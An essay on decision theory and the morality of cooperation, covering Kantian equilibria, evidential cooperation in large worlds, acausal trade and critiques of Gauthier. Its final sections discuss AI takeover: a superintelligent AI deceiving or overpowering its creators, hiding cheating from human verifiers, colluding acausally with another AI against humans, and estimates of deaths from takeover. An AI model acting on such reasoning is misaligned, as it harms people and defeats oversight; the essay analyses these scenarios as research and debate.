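Kowalik notes in *The Golden Rule as It Ought to Be* that the rule is most commonly put as "do to others what you would have them do to you". Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative asks a person to act only on principles that she could will everyone to follow. Both resemble Drescher's advice, but neither relies on a prediction of what others will do. A person can ask what would happen if everybody broke their promises while knowing that most people will keep theirs whatever she does. Drescher's agent has a reason to cooperate only if others would choose differently if she did, so she would lose that reason if she became certain that their choices were independent of hers.

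Some economists have built Kant's question into game theory. The best-known version comes from John Roemer. Roemer (2017), in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, has each player ask which strategy she would like everyone to play. In a symmetric game, where all players have the same options and payoffs, the answer is a simple Kantian equilibrium:

E* = the value of E that maximizes V(E; E, ..., E)

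V is a player's payoff, with her own strategy listed first and everyone else's after it. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, she considers changing only her own strategy.

Suppose two people fish the same lake, and each hour of fishing brings in 12 fish minus one for every hour the two of them fish in total. If each does the best she can given what the other does, both fish for 4 hours and catch 16 fish each. If each picks the number of hours she would like both of them to fish, both choose 3 hours and catch 18 each.

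No other choice of hours could give one of them more than 18 fish and the other at least 18. If they fished for equal hours, neither could catch more than 18. If they fished for unequal hours and each caught at least 18, whoever fished less would catch more than 18 if the other cut back to match her. That is impossible, because they would then be fishing for equal hours. Roemer proves the same result for every symmetric game in which a higher strategy by one player always helps the others, or always harms them.

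Kantian players do not always cooperate fully. Suppose mutual cooperation pays $2 each and mutual defection $1 each, while a lone defector gets $6 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If both players use the same probability of cooperating, the best one is two thirds, which earns each an average of $2.33. The pair earns $6 in total when only one defects, compared with $4 when both cooperate, so both do better on average if they sometimes defect.

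A follower of EDT who was certain the other fisher would match her hours would also fish for 3 hours. But Roemer doesn't assume any such link. If one person fishes for 3 hours, the other can catch 20.25 fish by staying for 4.5 hours. Roemer accepts that a Nash equilibrium is the rational solution when people meet only once. He thinks people ask the Kantian question when past experience or social convention gives them reason to trust one another. They may still care only about their own catch, so he distinguishes this way of choosing from altruism.

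Many people are what Roemer calls "conditional Kantians", who do their part once enough others do. One person might recycle if she sees that 30% of her town recycles, and another only at 70%. This helps explain why people recycle when nobody is watching, and why a strike can collapse after a few workers cross the picket line. Roemer develops the theory in his book *How We Cooperate* (2019).

Superrationality, Kantian optimization and team reasoning, in which people ask what "we" should do, all lead to the same mathematical definition. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) describes them as separate lines of research with different justifications, so we can't tell from the shared definition whether a player has to believe that others will choose as she does.

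In other models, people can be Kantian to a degree. *Universalizing and The We* describes one by Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, in which a number k measures how much weight an agent gives to the outcome that would result if everyone acted as she does. With the payoffs in the twin prisoner's dilemma, she cooperates if k is above 0.001. Alger and Weibull argue that evolution favors a k equal to the degree to which people tend to meet others of their own type. For example, if cooperators meet cooperators 20 percentage points more often than defectors do, k should evolve toward 0.2. In this model, people whose ancestors mostly met their own kind choose roughly as if they followed EDT.

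*Universalizing and The We* objects that an agent should be able to choose how Kantian to be. In its model, a player may "universalize", which makes her feel as well off as if the other player had made the same move as she did, even if he did not. With Hofstadter's payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and nothing, players who choose in the same way cooperate half the time. They feel as though they were earning $3 a game and actually earn $2.25, which is still better than the $1 from mutual defection. But the cooperation comes from the assumed feelings, and someone without them has no reason to cooperate.

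### A universe full of correlated strangers

Unlike the economists, Oesterheld relies on a link between choices. He applies it mainly to distant beings, because people on Earth are relatively few and usually have causal reasons to cooperate already.

The universe may be far larger than the part anyone can observe. Many cosmologists consider it spatially infinite, and some interpretations of quantum mechanics imply countless parallel branches. It probably contains many beings who think about strange decision problems much as people do. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal to promote the values of such beings because doing so is evidence that they will promote one's own. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred 2024) explains that ECL needs no physical contact and that the others never observe what one does.

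Having more players strengthens the case for giving, because small correlations add up. In Oesterheld's donation game, each player chooses between giving $2 to each of 19 others and taking $5. Suppose a player's giving raises the probability that each other player gives by d. Her expected gain from their giving is then 19 × $2 × d, which exceeds $5 when d is above 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With 2,000 players, the threshold falls to about 0.13 percentage points.

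Distant beings can't send each other money, but they may care about what happens in places they will never see. Suppose a woman wants only to reduce suffering, and little suffering remains where she lives. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 unit by her standards, or she can help create a society rich in art and science, which is worth 100 units to beings elsewhere who value those things. Some of those beings live in worlds with plenty of art and much suffering that they could easily relieve, so they face the same choice in reverse.

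Let there be a billion agents of each kind apart from her. Suppose that if she helps the other side, each of them becomes one percentage point more likely to do the same:

- Ten million more art lovers relieve suffering, which is worth 1,000 million units to her.
- Ten million more of the agents who share her values promote art instead of reducing suffering, which costs her 10 million units.
- She gives up 1 unit herself.

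She gains about 990 million units, so she should help. The second line shows that if her link with agents who share her values stays at one percentage point, she gains by helping only when her link with the art lovers is above about 0.01 points, a hundredth as strong. Multiplying the number of agents on both sides would barely change this ratio. In a vast universe her own sacrifice is negligible, but she still gains nothing by helping if she is linked only to agents who share her values.

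The objection that people are correlated only with near copies of themselves is therefore serious. Oesterheld replies that agents with very different minds and goals can all follow EDT, so there are probably many agents with different values who consider the same argument. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how strongly such agents' choices are correlated.

### Whose values, and how much weight?

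Oesterheld shows that if all the agents make perfectly correlated choices and are in equivalent positions, each should help others whenever this does more good by their standards than she could do by her own. More generally, he argues that all the cooperating agents should maximize the same weighted sum of their goals.

Choosing the weights is harder when agents are not equally placed. In one of his examples, three people own different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake and must send each other slices without communicating. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, the second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and the third likes both equally. Many exchanges would leave all three better off than keeping their own cake, but it is unclear how much vanilla the first can expect in return for sending the second a slice of strawberry. Gauthier's bargainers faced a similar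 choice among agreements, but they could talk. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats the situation as a collective prisoner's dilemma in which nobody can communicate or enforce a deal.

Oesterheld recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that wiser, better-informed descendants, including any superintelligent AI, can reason well about cooperation with distant agents. This advice doesn't require detailed guesses about what aliens value. He also thinks people should worry less about spreading their own values. Treutlein notes that someone who campaigns for her values gains evidence that agents with rival values are campaigning too, and the efforts may cancel out.

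Oesterheld argues that not knowing what distant beings value doesn't justify simply promoting one's own values, because nobody knows how common their own values are either. People on Earth disagree widely, and no group has special reason to think its values dominate elsewhere.

### Weak links and unknown effects

Arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes can seem like Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets someone's wallet by promising an astronomical reward that he almost certainly cannot deliver. Oesterheld thinks ECL is different because a small chance of being linked to each of a billion agents makes it nearly certain that one is linked to some. Similarly, if each ball in a box of a million has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. But this reasoning requires the chances to be mostly independent.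 If the real uncertainty is whether acausal reasoning is sound at all, either all the links count or none do, and a larger universe does not make it more likely that they count.

Some links might also be negative, so that cooperating is evidence that others defect. Oesterheld considers this unlikely, because learning that one agent cooperates would normally raise anyone's estimate of how many others do. Negative links are also limited in how common they can be. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C do the same, so three agents can't all be opposites of one another, though they can all be alike.

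The number of useful links may still be much smaller than the number of similar agents. A woman who gives to charity because of an argument about acausal influence is like the voter who votes only because of a calculation. Her choice is linked mainly to the choices of others who accept such arguments, not to those of the many who give out of kindness.

A different worry is that her choices may be correlated with the acts of beings she cannot imagine, with consequences that could be hugely good or bad. Defenders of ECL reply that if such correlations exist, they exist whether or not she thinks about them, so someone who ignores ECL and works to improve the lives of farm animals has the same unknown effects. This reply shows that the problem isn't peculiar to ECL, but not that anyone can estimate whether cooperating does more good than harm.

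In an infinite universe, infinitely many linked agents might each gain $1 or each gain $10. Both totals are infinite, so comparing them with ordinary arithmetic doesn't show that $10 each is better. Several proposals for comparing infinite outcomes give that answer, but none is fully satisfactory.

ECL still interests only a small group of researchers. Some of the work took place at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), but CLR's *Overview* of the literature states that the subject is not currently one of the center's research priorities.

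### From acausal trade to ordinary decency

ECL relies on agents being alike, whereas acausal trade relies on agents predicting each other, even if they have nothing in common. One civilization might value animal welfare and another might value beautiful paperclips. If each can work out that the other will help it if and only if it helps in return, the first makes some paperclips and the second gives some animals good lives, though they never exchange a message. Each has to predict an agent that is predicting it, which could lead to an endless regress. FairBot avoids this regress by using proofs, but that requires detailed knowledge of the other agent. Oesterheld therefore thinks humans can use correlation now, while writers on acausal trade usually have superintelligent AI in mind.

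Critch, who adapted FairBot to proofs of limited length, thinks that people who worry about acausal trade focus too much on bargains between two civilizations. He argues that it would be more efficient for a civilization to work out what most others would value or tolerate and act on that. He calls this idea "acausal normalcy" and expects the resulting norms to be mostly familiar. He thinks moral philosophers have long been working out such norms, very approximately.

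To show that this reasoning need not be circular, he uses Payor's lemma, which is simpler than Löb's theorem. Let S be the statement "if there is a proof that everyone keeps the norm, then everyone keeps it." Suppose each agent will keep the norm if it finds a proof of S.

1. If everyone keeps the norm, S is true, because an "if–then" statement with a true conclusion is true.
2. So anyone with a proof that everyone keeps the norm can turn it into a proof of S.
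3. If there is a proof of S, all the agents find it and keep the norm.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if there is a proof that everyone keeps the norm, then everyone keeps it. This is S itself, so the agents now have a proof of it.
5. They all keep the norm.

The proof works for any norm that agents treat in this way, including a pointless or cruel one. It explains how agents who never meet could all come to follow a norm, but not which norm they would choose.

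Critch suggests that respect for boundaries is a likely candidate for a norm that could spread across the universe. Under this norm, people should ask before entering someone's home, and a civilization should ask before visiting another's planet. A norm of copying each season's fashions seems too shallow to spread so widely. Critch thinks boundaries matter to any living thing that has an inside to protect, but he does not argue for this at length. He doesn't expect such norms to compel anyone. Humans often ignore them, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey them automatically, so he does not regard them as a solution to AI safety.

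### Did evolution select people who act this way?

People helped strangers and kept promises long before anyone wrote about decision theory. One explanation is that evolution selected for these dispositions, much as the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker rescues only travelers who will pay. A "Parfitian filter" is any process that selects only agents with a certain disposition, including a disposition to do things that no longer benefit them. Parents who felt no drive to care for their children left fewer descendants, so most people alive today feel that drive, even though caring for a child may take more from a parent than it ever gives back.

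On this view, moral feelings are how people experience such dispositions. This could explain why participants in the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's experiments kept insisting that an act was wrong after the experimenters had ruled out every harm the participants could name. If the disposition was useful because of what it implied about other people, participants would not find its benefit by looking for good effects.

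Oesterheld agrees that evolution could favor such reasoning. On a planet where near copies of the inhabitants regularly appeared and played donation games with them, those who cooperated with their copies would out-reproduce those who always defected. Relatives on Earth are a little like near copies. But the same cooperation could have evolved more simply through fondness for relatives and neighbors, and Oesterheld takes the rarity of explicit superrational reasoning as evidence that it matters little here. He also cites a study by Ilan Fischer in which people cooperated more in a one-shot dilemma if they thought the other player was likely to choose as they did. This fits the idea that people take the correlation between their choices into account, though people who have already decided to cooperate may simply assume that others are like them.

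Critics of the filter idea raise two further problems. First, a filter also lets through anyone who can fool it, so evolution may produce an arms race between deception and detection. Gauthier's theory shares this difficulty. Second, parents appear to love their children. The ordinary explanation, that evolution gave people a concern for their children, accounts for how parents behave, though supporters of the filter idea say it is simpler to suppose that parents are selfish but follow an unusual decision theory.

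The filter also gives a weaker reason than the driver. The driver responds to a forecast of what the traveler will decide, while a mother is alive partly because her ancestors had genes that she shares. Neglecting her child might be evidence that she lacks those genes, but it would not change whether her own parents cared for her. Her position resembles the smoking lesion more than Newcomb's problem, so FDT gives her no extra reason to look after the child. A history of selection can explain why most people feel obliged to help without giving a reason to help to someone who doesn't feel obliged.

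## Whether such cooperation amounts to morality

Gauthier, Drescher and Oesterheld all offer reasons to help others that appeal only to the helper's own goals, and so could motivate someone who feels no obligation. But acting on these reasons may not amount to morality. Most people think morality protects the powerless and involves concern for them for their own sake. Carlsmith argues that Gauthier's theory does not protect the powerless and has difficulty accounting for such concern. The same objections apply to the other theories of cooperation, though not always with equal force.

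### Big and Little

Carlsmith imagines two men, Big and Little, who care only about their own happiness. Each can make one happy day for himself or two for the other. With only these options they face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and Gauthier would have each make two days for the other. But Big is much stronger, so he can also make three happy days for himself by burning Little alive.

| | Big's happy days | Little's happy days |
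|---|---|---|
| **Both keep** | 1 | 1 |
| **Both give** | 2 | 2 |
| **Little gives, Big keeps** | 3 | 0 |
| **Big burns Little** | 3 | He dies |

Big would get two days from an agreement to give, but he gets three from burning Little. He therefore has no reason to make the agreement, and Gauthier's theory does not require him to spare Little. Little could offer to give every time and ask only for his life in return. Big would then have three days, two from Little and one he makes for himself, which is no more than he gets from burning Little.

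The less Little can contribute, the less Big needs to gain from burning him to do it. If Little can give only 1.1 happy days, Carlsmith says, Big will burn him for 1.2. This assumes that otherwise both would give. If Big is willing to make threats, he would do better to demand Little's 1.1 days and keep his own, for a total of 2.1, so Little would survive as something like a serf. If Little has nothing to offer, Big can ignore his interests. Gauthier's proviso does not protect Little either, because it covers only people who intend to cooperate.

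### Would another theory save Little?

A link between the two men's choices does not help, because Big gets only two days by giving even if Little is certain to give whenever Big does. An exact copy of Big could do to Big whatever Big can do to it, but Little cannot burn Big.

Big's choice may also be linked to the choices of people stronger than him. Suppose dying in a fire is as bad for Big as losing 1,000 happy days, and he has a chance s of one day being at the mercy of someone stronger. Let d be how much more likely that person is to spare Big if Big spares Little than if he doesn't. If Big spares Little, he loses one happy day and gains about 1,000 × s × d, so under EDT he should do it if s × d is above about 0.001. If s is 1%, d must be above about 10 percentage points.

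This resembles Drescher's line of givers, and it can fail in the same way. An agent that knows it is the strongest has nobody to fear, so the second strongest can expect no mercy whatever it does and has no reason to show any, and so on down to Big. The argument works only while agents are unsure of their rank. Some writers think every rational agent should be unsure, because a large universe may always contain someone stronger. But the argument also requires the stronger agent's choice to be linked to Big's, and a far more capable agent may not reason much like him.

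*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) argues that even the strongest agents should be unsure whether they live in a simulation whose creators want to see how they treat the weak and have removed all evidence of the outside world, even from mathematics and logic. Soares has a general objection to the hope that this kind of uncertainty will make agents kind. He sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness, since they could just as well reward an agent for pursuing its own goals efficiently or for filling the world with corkscrews.

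Letting Little read Big's code does not help either. In a program equilibrium, each player must get at least as much as it could secure against hostile opponents. Big can secure three days by burning Little, whatever program Little submits, so an arrangement that gives Big only two days is not an equilibrium.

Powerful third parties who read Big's code could do more. Soares considers an agent that sometimes plays a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Its other opponents cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with them and with the rock. With the twins' payoffs, the agent gains $1,000 each time it exploits a rock and loses $999,000 each time one of these opponents refuses to cooperate as a result. It should therefore cooperate with rocks if such opponents make up more than one in a thousand of the players it expects to meet. Soares doubts that the universe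 contains many of them, and adds that their wealth matters more than their number, because they can protect the weak only if they have something to withhold.

Repetition can lead even selfish causal agents to cooperate, but a player who cannot retaliate benefits less from it. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* notes that researchers have only recently begun to study how unequal power affects direct reciprocity, in which partners repay each other's behavior.

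Updatelessness could save Little only if Big, when choosing his policy, also set aside his knowledge that he is the stronger man.

### Moral status and bargaining power

Unlike Little, a deer cannot make an offer. Nor can it keep an agreement, inspect a program or follow an argument about correlated choices, so someone who tortures deer for fun breaks no bargain with them. Under Oesterheld's proposal, she might have a reason to stop if distant agents who care about animals were likely to do something for her values in return. The deer's suffering would then count only as much as those agents cared about it.

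Future people cannot repay anyone alive today. EDT gives a woman no reason to save resources for them, because she can already see what earlier generations left her, and her own saving would be no further evidence about it. UDT could give her a reason if she judges policies without knowing which generation she belongs to, just as it tells the person at the front of Drescher's line to give.

A healthy worker has a selfish reason to support care for people who become severely disabled, since she might have an accident. She has no such reason to support people who were severely disabled from birth, because she knows she was not. Many of them have relatives who love them and can bargain on their behalf, but Carlsmith asks whether morality should leave the powerless so dependent on what the powerful happen to want.

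The philosopher T. M. Scanlon also bases morality on what people could agree to, but he accepts that his contract covers only part of morality and that the reasons not to torture a deer come from another part. Gauthier can't say this, because he wants to build morality only from agents pursuing whatever goals they have.

Gauthier's theory also makes a person's moral status depend on how well they can detect lies. A con artist has a reason to deal honestly with Bob only if Bob would otherwise see through the con, so a clumsy con artist might owe Bob honesty when a skilled one would not. Carlsmith asks whether owning a lie detector would raise a person's moral status. He also imagines a machine that isn't conscious but is useful to cooperate with, and that strongly "prefers" that nobody bring gummy bears into a certain patch of desert. Under Gauthier's theory, people would have the same kind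 of reason to keep gummy bears out of that patch as they have not to beat someone up.

Better cooperation among the strong can be bad for everyone else. Carlsmith cites Carole Pateman and Charles Mills, who use the idea of a social contract to examine how one group can coordinate to dominate another. The theory of correlated choice doesn't rule this out. If two slaveholders are near copies of each other, EDT and FDT can give each a reason to return the other's escaped slaves.

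### The man in the alley

Carlsmith's other example concerns motive. One night, an egoist looking for fun finds a homeless man asleep in an alley, beats him up and gets away with it. Suppose the homeless man has enough to offer that Gauthier's bargain covers him. The egoist has then broken a rule he would have accepted, because being someone who keeps such rules lets him benefit from cooperation.

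On this account, the egoist has made a complicated mistake about his own interests, like saving too little for retirement. The homeless man's pain matters only as the reason he would have insisted on a rule against beatings. People don't ordinarily think about such an act this way. If the egoist came to feel guilty, he would presumably think about the man he hurt rather than the terms of a hypothetical bargain. Other people would also blame him, though they don't usually blame someone who harms herself by choosing a homeopath over chemotherapy.

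An egoist who follows one of the other theories is no better in this respect. Under EDT, the beating is evidence that others will treat him badly. Under FDT, it is the output of a procedure that others may also be running, and under UDT, it is part of a policy that he would have judged bad in advance. In each case, he would stop caring about the beating if it were no longer linked to his own welfare.

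However, agents who cooperate for these reasons need not be egoists. The woman who promotes art for the sake of distant art lovers, for example, cares about those who suffer and cooperates in order to help them. The objection about motive is therefore a problem for anyone trying to derive moral concern from cooperation, but not for people who already have that concern and cooperate to act on it.

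Carlsmith once thought this objection more or less decisive against Gauthier, but now finds it less convincing. He is sympathetic to subjectivism, the view that what a person has reason to do depends on what she cares about. A subjectivist can say that it is good to care about the homeless man, but must usually admit that an egoist who doesn't care makes no mistake in beating him. Gauthier can agree that people who care should act on their concern, and he can also offer the egoist a reason not to beat the man. Any reason that moves an agent who wants only paperclips must at some point involve paperclips. It seems unfair to ask for a morality that binds agents regardless of what they want and then complain that it appeals to their desires.

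Carlsmith also thinks that ordinary moral life involves more reputation and reciprocity than philosophers tend to admit. Morality often feels like a burden, and Gauthier can explain why people who resent it should still do what it requires. But they will look for ways to do less. Such an agent would deceive others about its loyalty, or make them worse at judging character, whenever being disposed to do so did not harm its prospects for cooperation.

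Gauthier hopes people will not stay so calculating. In a chapter called "The Liberal Individual", he suggests that people who take part in fair and beneficial arrangements naturally come to care about their partners, especially when they do something together that none could do alone, such as playing in an orchestra. Friendship may work similarly. People want a friendship to be good for both sides, and once it is, they can stop tracking what each side gets from it. Carlsmith finds this picture attractive and adds that giving other people's preferences some weight may take less thought than working out each time how they affect one's own interests.

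But this claim is about human psychology and need not be true of other rational agents. It also doesn't help Little, since this kind of affection grows between people who already have a reason to cooperate.

### What powerful agents owe to people with nothing to offer

Soares thinks people often mistake agents that follow LDT for friendly ones. In one of his examples, someone offers such an agent the two boxes from Newcomb's problem but decides whether to fill the opaque one without predicting the agent's choice. The agent takes both, because it one-boxes in the original problem only when the contents depend on its decision. Likewise, it cooperates with others only when their help depends on whether it cooperates.

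Soares applies this to powerful AI. People might hope that an AI that wanted only paperclips would leave humanity a share of the universe in return for having created it. He replies that the AI would owe its creators nothing if they would have released it whatever it was going to do. To trade with it, they would have to make their decision to release it depend on whether it would really share. That requires understanding its mind well enough to tell an AI that would keep the bargain from one that only seems like it would.

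Suppose the AI's creators find its code hard to follow, guess that there is a 50% chance it will hand over half the universe, and release it because a quarter of the universe on average seems better than nothing. They would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so the AI gains nothing by being honest. Its code might even include parts too complicated for humans to understand, so that more capable agents could verify that it would cooperate with them while it cheated the humans.

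Soares adds that anyone who could check such a bargain could probably build an AI that shared human values, and so would not need to trade. He expects a superintelligent AI to trick or overpower its creators before any bargaining begins.

A commenter on his essay describes how AIs might also cooperate at humanity's expense. Suppose people refuse to release an AI that wants paperclips unless it promises them half the universe. The AI expects people to release the next AI, which wants staples, without such safeguards. It could therefore refuse the humans' terms and make an acausal deal with the second AI, which would fill three quarters of the universe with paperclips and one quarter with staples. Both AIs would do better than if the first had accepted, and the humans would get nothing.

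### Could a tiny share be enough?

Another critic agrees that decision theory will not get humanity a large share of the universe, but thinks Soares fails to rule out a much smaller share. An AI might spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what existing people want, and even a trillionth of the reachable universe is enormous.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) estimates what an AI that had seized power would give up by keeping people alive. The main loss would be time, because the AI would have to build its industry around them. It would probably lose less than a month and less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Redwood Research gives about an 85% chance that the AI would have a motive to accept this, either because it cared slightly about people or because someone else would compensate it. It still expects a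 takeover to kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction, partly because the AI might kill many people while seizing power. These are rough guesses, and one reader who accepted the reasoning gave only a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little.

An AI that cares slightly about people might also be unwilling to make even a small sacrifice for them. A billionth of the universe could be an entire galaxy, and an AI that values its last galaxy as much as its first would give one up only if it valued people more than that galaxy. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* adds that competition between AIs might eliminate such slight concern before they learned to coordinate.

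Soares accepts that real concern for people would be enough for an AI to spare them. In *But why would the AI kill us*, he points out that horses, despite losing their economic use, are still around because some people like them. He doubts whether anyone knows how to make an AI care about people that way. He also worries that a trace of concern could take the wrong form, such as granting people foolish wishes that ruin them. Christiano replies that someone who wanted to help weaker creatures would normally ask what they wanted and would not impose help they considered as bad as death.

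The suggestion that someone might compensate the AI is closer to decision theory. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if humanity succeeds in building an AI that shares its values, it should later run many realistic simulations of civilizations like ours at the moment when an AI takes over. Any simulated AI that left people alone on their planet would receive ten real planets. An AI that had just taken over could not tell whether it was in a simulation. If it values planets equally, it should spare humanity when:

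10 × q > 1 − q

It should therefore spare humanity if q, the probability that it is in one of these simulations, is above 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi accepts that this is in effect an acausal trade, in which people in worlds where things went well give up resources so that people in worlds where things did not go well survive.

Soares replied that people in the surviving worlds might be too few to pay. If their worlds are 2⁷⁵ times rarer than the others, they could hardly buy back a single star with everything they had. He added that they would have many lost civilizations to choose from, and that the AI might get better offers elsewhere. After a longer private discussion, Soares conceded that simulators could make the AI a credible offer and that the share of aliens who would pay because of such an agreement is not vanishingly small. He still thinks that much of the hope depends on the whims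 of aliens who might buy copies of people's minds from the AI, so the outcome would probably be strange rather than nice.

Even if the trade works, the objection about the weak remains. The people the AI spares have nothing to give it. They survive because someone powerful cares about them, as Little would if a rich altruist bribed Big. Matolcsi replies that people today share the credit, because their willingness to trade if they win is linked to that of the people who do win. Soares compares this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and says that he would have done the same if he were big and strong.

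It is also unclear why the winners would give anything up. Matolcsi worries that once he and his friends are safe, he may no longer want to give up ten planets to save strangers, so he wants to commit himself now. A commenter replies that this is like a child vowing to spend his adult fortune on comic books and action figures, and that the child will do what he thinks best once he grows up.

### Forgetting who one is

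The strongest attempt to defend Little extends that commitment back to before anyone knows whether they will win. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it. Gauthier rejected this device, and his bargainers know exactly how strong they are. But a follower of UDT already sets aside some of what she knows when she chooses a policy. If she sets aside enough, she will no longer know which person she is. A commenter on Soares's essay hopes that a fully developed UDT would require this, though he admits the idea could be crazy.

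Suppose Big judges policies from a standpoint at which he gives probability w to being the weaker man, and suppose he expects the other man to follow the same policy. With death in the fire again counting as a loss of 1,000 happy days, the two policies are worth:

- The stronger man burns the weaker: 3 × (1 − w) − 1,000 × w = 3 − 1,003w.
- Both give: 2.

Giving is better if w is above 1/1,003, or about 0.1%. So Big only has to give a little weight to the possibility that he would have been Little, even though he knows that it is false.

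The calculation also assumes a particular kind of selfishness, in which Big wants happiness for himself, whoever he turns out to be. If he instead wants happiness for Big in particular, then even after forgetting who he is, he would still prefer that Big burn Little, and would accept the risk that he is Little.

Two agents with different goals might still make a deal from behind the veil. In *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*, a scientist has written two superintelligent AIs that differ only in their goals. One shares human values and the other wants to make paperclips. She tosses a coin to decide which to start, and starts the one with human values. Years later, this AI learns about the coin toss. Should it make paperclips for the sake of the AI she never started?

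One reply proposes that whichever AI runs should turn 60% of the universe into paperclips and leave 40% to humanity. The paperclip maximizer prefers a certain 60% to an even chance of everything, because it expects more paperclips. Humans prefer a certain 40% to the same gamble, because the first part of the universe they receive meets their most important needs. Like FairBot, each AI would carry out its side only if it could prove that the other would do so too. Both sides would welcome the deal before the coin toss that decides which AI runs. But if the AI with human values then ran, it would be giving up 60% of the only universe it may care about, for the benefit of an agent that does not exist.

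This deal protects those who could have won the coin toss. A deer would have been powerless whichever way the coin landed, so neither AI has any reason to include the deer. To protect it, an agent must imagine that it might have been a deer, which is a much bigger step than imagining that a coin might have landed differently.

It is hard to see what would persuade a selfish agent to take that step. Parfit's traveler gets a ride because her driver foresees that she will pay, but nobody will reward Big for choosing as though he might have been Little. Big also never stood behind a veil of ignorance, so he made no promise there to keep. One commenter on Matolcsi's proposal, who cares only about the real world, sees no independent reason to honor plans that looked best before he knew which world was real.

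Carlsmith's objection to Gauthier's hypothetical bargain also applies here, so a defender must explain why this standpoint, rather than another, has authority over Big. Christiano has asked how far back an updateless agent should go. It could stop when it first understood the argument, or go back to its first coherent beliefs, or to a state in which it did not know its own values or even basic arithmetic. If it no longer knows its values, it has no utility function for comparing policies, so it needs some way to combine the goals of everyone it might turn out to be.

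Big might adopt the impartial standpoint because it seems arbitrary to him that he is the strong one rather than Little. That would be a good reason, but someone moved by it already gives Little's interests some weight for their own sake.
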